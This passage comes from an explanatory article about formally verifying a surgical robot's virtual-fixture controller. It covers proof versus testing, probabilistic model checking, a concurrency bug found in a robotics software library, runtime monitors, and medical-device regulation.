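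Separate theorems also cover imperfect sensors and brakes. If the robot's measured position may be wrong by up to a certain distance, the controller adds that distance to the gap it keeps from obstacles. It also adds the largest possible speed error to the speed reading. If the brakes may deliver only a known fraction of the commanded force, it uses that fraction to calculate the stopping distance. These theorems guarantee that no collision will occur while the robot is moving, although an obstacle may still run into it once it has stopped.

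A comparable margin for the surgical robot would stop the tool short of each plane by the largest possible position error, so the surgeon could not remove all the bone that the plan allowed. The ground-robot work also treats unpredictable behaviour more cautiously. In one theorem, obstacles may change direction any number of times between the robot's decisions, and the robot is given only their maximum speed. A surgical controller could similarly assume the fastest change of force that a hand can produce, instead of relying on a known rate.

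Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, proved safety and liveness for a robot that follows curved paths between waypoints. Liveness here means that at any time while the robot is moving and has not passed its waypoint, some sequence of permitted accelerations will take it there within the speed limits. The liveness proof took 225,607 automated steps and 589 user interventions, compared with 53,883 and 279 for safety. KeYmaera X rechecked the finished proofs in 73 and 23 seconds respectively. Like Theorem 2, these guarantees assume perfect sensing, although the model tolerates small departures from the ideal path.

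Ishii adapted this waypoint model to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (October 2026), and proved safety and liveness again for the adapted version. Ishii then ran Autoware in two simulators and checked the recorded runs against the model's assumptions. The simulated vehicles came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of their target positions and 0.8 metres per second of their target speeds. Kouskoulas and colleagues did not report comparing the surgical robot with their model in this way.

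## What the case teaches about approving medical robots

Kouskoulas and colleagues used the surgical robot partly to test their method. They hoped to give robot builders a new design tool, and to learn how the logics and theorem provers had to improve before engineers could use them widely. Some of their lessons therefore apply to other machines.

Kouskoulas and colleagues describe delay as a general problem for designers of complex control algorithms, because behaviour that needs a lot of computation may only be practical on a digital processor. A manufacturer arguing that a robot's software is safe should therefore state the longest time the robot can go without reacting, and take that figure from the real machine.

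The group also recommended proof as an aid to design, because a failed attempt shows the designer where to look. "It leads you to the problem," Kouskoulas said in a Carnegie Mellon University press release (2013). "You then have to be creative to find the solution." Here the group solved the problem by returning to an older kind of damping and combining it with prediction.

Their other lesson was that testing alone cannot clear a device of this kind. Kouskoulas and Platzer thought that this had consequences for regulators.

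### The public claims and the published record

In the press release, Kouskoulas predicted that the techniques would "change how people build robotic surgery systems". He and Platzer said that formal verification could also change how regulators evaluate new devices, because it gives more assurance than even the most rigorous testing. Platzer described existing certification procedures as trial-and-error testing and said they were not appropriate for devices that depend so heavily on software.

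Platzer made a stronger claim on a later project page at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). He wrote that medical robots are a challenge for the approval processes of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency and the TÜV inspection bodies, and that proofs about a physical model of the robot offer "a possible way out". He described the skull-base robot's two errors as "so subtle that they needed proofs", and added that state-of-the-art software engineering, testing and validation had not found them.

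The foam and cadaver experiments used the 2008 rule, but the acute-angle flaw belongs to the later subtractive rule. Both accounts leave the impression that thorough testing missed the flaws and proof then found them, which is misleading for this one. Kouskoulas said in the press release that the robot and its control algorithm had gone through extensive tests, including on cadavers, and had worked in the configurations the testers tried. Kouskoulas may have had later tests in mind, but the 2013 paper mentions none.

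The tests could have missed the delay flaw, because the 2008 rule also reacted late and a surgeon drilling bone would hardly have moved fast enough to expose it. But the group did not need a proof to notice that flaw. The acute-angle flaw is a better example of a subtle error, although the designers already suspected a problem there.

Carnegie Mellon University also announced that the group had verified the new controller as "safe and reliable", but Theorem 2 covers only safety. It does not guarantee that the tool can move away from a plane.

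So the case does not show proof outperforming testing on the same algorithm. A tester who shared the designers' suspicion might have found the acute-angle flaw quickly. In the 30-degree wedge used earlier to illustrate it, at least a sixth of all push directions send a tool at the corner out of the permitted region, so a few simulated pushes there would probably have revealed the flaw.

A narrower argument for proof still holds. Testers have to think of trying an acute corner, whereas no one can complete a proof for every arrangement of planes without accounting for that corner.

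### What trials and probabilities can add

Physical trials can reveal errors that the model leaves out. The proof assumes exact measurements, so a regulator who had seen only the proof would have had no reason to expect the overcut in the cadaver heads. Trials with surgeons can also show whether they would tolerate a boundary that makes the tool stick.

A regulator may also want to know how likely a failure is. An ordinary model checker explores every state that a finite model can reach, and a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM also calculates the probability of reaching it. In *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Ayub and Hasan (2017) used PRISM to analyse a virtual-fixture algorithm for a neurosurgical robot and verified properties concerning the probability that the tool leaves its boundary. As a check, they ran the algorithm on Al-Zahrawi, a remotely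 operated robot for minimally invasive surgery. They report that the analysis gave insights that an earlier attempt to use formal methods on the problem had not.

Ayub and Hasan's *Formal probabilistic analysis of a surgical robot control algorithm* (2018) extended the work to cubic, hexagonal and irregular boundaries. It modeled the algorithm and its surroundings as a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state.

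Unlike the 2013 proof, this approach requires someone to measure or assume how often a surgeon pushes in each direction, and the resulting probability of a breach is only as accurate as those figures. The modeller also has to divide continuous quantities such as position and force into a finite number of values. *Applying Mathematical Logic to Create Zero-Defect Software* (Kouskoulas, Fu and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual difficulty, which is that a model with too little detail misses the problem and one with too much has more states than a computer can explore. Analysing a few chosen shapes also leaves other shapes unchecked, while Theorem 2 covers every finite set of flat planes.

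A probability is useful where no guarantee is possible. No controller can rule out every registration error, but an engineer could estimate how often an error of a given size would take the drill into a nerve.

### A proof about code

Theorem 2 is about a design, which a programmer could still implement wrongly. Another part of the software could also give the algorithm the wrong position. The article by Kouskoulas, Fu and colleagues describes a bug that could have caused this second problem. They found it in the Surgical Assistant Workstation, an open-source software library that Johns Hopkins created with Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot. Researchers used the library with the da Vinci and several other systems.

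One process in the library, the writer, keeps recording the robot's state, including the position and speed of its joints, in a ring of numbered slots. Other processes, the readers, copy a slot whenever they need its data. No process has to wait for another, so a reader may copy a slot while the writer is changing it. Each slot has a version number so that readers can detect this. A reader checks the number before and after copying the data. If the number has changed, the reader discards the copy and can try again.

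The group tried and failed to prove that this procedure always detects a corrupted copy. The writer changes a slot's version number shortly before it replaces the data. Suppose a reader selects a slot and then stalls while the writer goes round the ring, returns to that slot, changes the version number and starts to replace the data. If the reader resumes at that moment, it reads the new number, copies a mixture of old and new data, and finds the same number when it checks again. It therefore accepts a copy that might combine one joint's current angle with another joint's old one.

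The group corrected the procedure so that the reader checks, just before copying, whether the writer is at that slot. They then proved that a reader using the corrected procedure never accepts corrupted data.

The library's developers ran an automated suite of more than 1,100 tests every night. Such tests generally can't find errors that depend on the exact timing of several processes, and testers usually can't recreate the timing even when something goes wrong. The library is a better example than the skull-base robot of proof finding what testing had missed, because its developers had a substantial test programme for the faulty software.

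The article makes clear that the result is narrow. It covers one property of one component, about 2,000 lines of code that the group reduced to two short functions in a simplified form of C. The group still wanted to prove that the data are recent and that a reader can't keep failing forever. This kind of proof also would not have found the acute-angle flaw, which was in the design. A program that correctly carried out the subtractive rule as Kazanzides wrote it would still have been unsafe.

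A robot needs both its design and its code to be right, and a regulator would want one argument that covers both. In *Towards Zero-Defect Surgical Robot Systems*, Kouskoulas (2014) gave "safe and accurate incisions, according to preoperative plan" as an example of what such an argument might establish. The results about individual components would be its axioms, or starting assumptions. But the group had used one logic for the library and another for the control algorithm, and Kouskoulas listed how to combine results from different logics as an open research question.

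### Checking the model while the robot runs

Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex, a method for checking during operation that a machine still fits its verified model. As Platzer explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex turns the model into a monitor, a small program that compares the machine's behaviour with the model.

The monitor starts as a formula in dL:

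⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺)

Here α is one pass through the model's loop, x stands for the model's variables and x⁺ for their newly observed values. The formula is true if some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. ModelPlex uses a proof to reduce the formula to arithmetic that a computer can evaluate while the machine works. If the arithmetic comes out false, the machine has done something the model does not allow, and the safety proof no longer applies. Engineers can also use a monitor to check the decisions of an unverified controller. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose whole state cannot be observed exactly.

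A monitor of this kind could have tested some of the doubtful assumptions behind Theorem 2. It could have rejected a scaling factor larger than the model permits. It could also have compared the surgeon's force at the start and end of each step to show how often the force changed at a different rate from the one the controller had used. But if a sudden push carried the tool across a plane within a single step, the monitor would detect the mismatch only after the crossing.

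An error in registering the skull would be harder to detect. The robot would calculate its distance from a misplaced plane, the tool would move exactly as the model predicted, and every check would pass while the drill removed the wrong bone. The team would need a separate measurement of the skull to notice the error.

A robot also needs a safe way to respond to a warning. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified component that stops a nuclear inspection robot when it comes too close to an obstacle. According to the paper, a robot may stop somewhere hazardous, so a complete safety argument also has to define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. The same problem would arise if a surgical robot stopped with its drill against a nerve.

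### Regulation and later work

FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) advises manufacturers who want to market a device in the United States. It quotes a regulation that requires them to validate a device's design, including "software validation and risk analysis, where appropriate". The agency recommends certain documents but accepts other approaches that meet the legal requirements, so a manufacturer could offer a machine-checked proof as part of its evidence. This is a smaller role for proof than Kouskoulas and Platzer had in mind in 2013, because the regulation leaves the method of validation to the manufacturer.

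Surgical robots also have their own international standard, IEC 80601-2-77 (2019), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical and mechanical hazards, excessive radiation, extreme temperatures, and the accuracy and reliability of a robot's controls and instruments. Japan's medical-device regulator, the PMDA, notes in *IEC 80601-2-77 Ed.1* that surgical robots vary widely in purpose, mechanical structure and control method, and that the standard is based on characteristics they are assumed to share. A proof like Theorem 2, by contrast, depends on the details of one control method. A draft second edition, ISO's *IEC/DIS 80601-2-77*, is out for comment and will replace the first.

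Researchers well beyond surgery have come to the view that tests are not enough. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. Their survey lists the 2013 verification alongside work on driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and robot swarms, although the skull-base robot is hardly autonomous, since it moves only when the surgeon pushes.

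A project at Aalborg University, *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot*, applied a different kind of proof to surgical control. The method separates safe positions from unsafe ones with a mathematical barrier and shows that the controlled tool cannot cross it. The team constructed some barriers by hand and others with a software tool, and ran the controllers on a first-generation da Vinci robot. One application was a virtual fixture for a beating heart, where the boundary has to move with the tissue, whereas Theorem 2 covers only stationary planes.

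Other developers of virtual fixtures have concentrated on measurement. In *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics*, Larby, Kershaw and colleagues (2025) describe a robot they built to hold a drill on a planned line while a veterinary surgeon pushes it into a dog's elbow. The arm could return to the same position to within a fraction of a millimetre, but the position it reported could be wrong by millimetres. This was the main problem the engineers had to solve, and a proof that assumed perfect position readings would not have covered it. They added a camera system that tracks the bone and the drill and keeps correcting the guide. In trials on 16 3D-printed bones, the robot was precise enough for the procedure, and the results suggested smaller errors in the drill's angle and exit point than with custom-made physical guides.

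The effort required may also have limited the use of formal proof. In their companion article, Kouskoulas and colleagues wrote that the tools were sometimes difficult to apply to larger components, because the proof becomes more complicated as the component does. The article on the software library adds that the methods were hard to use and often required smaller reasoning steps than an engineer would take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, but those proofs concern ordinary software, not physical motion.

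Checking a finished proof takes much less work than writing one. Kouskoulas and colleagues put their final models and proofs online, so a regulator could have rerun the proof without following its individual steps. The regulator would have had to trust the theorem prover, and would still have needed evidence from the real robot that the model's assumptions held.
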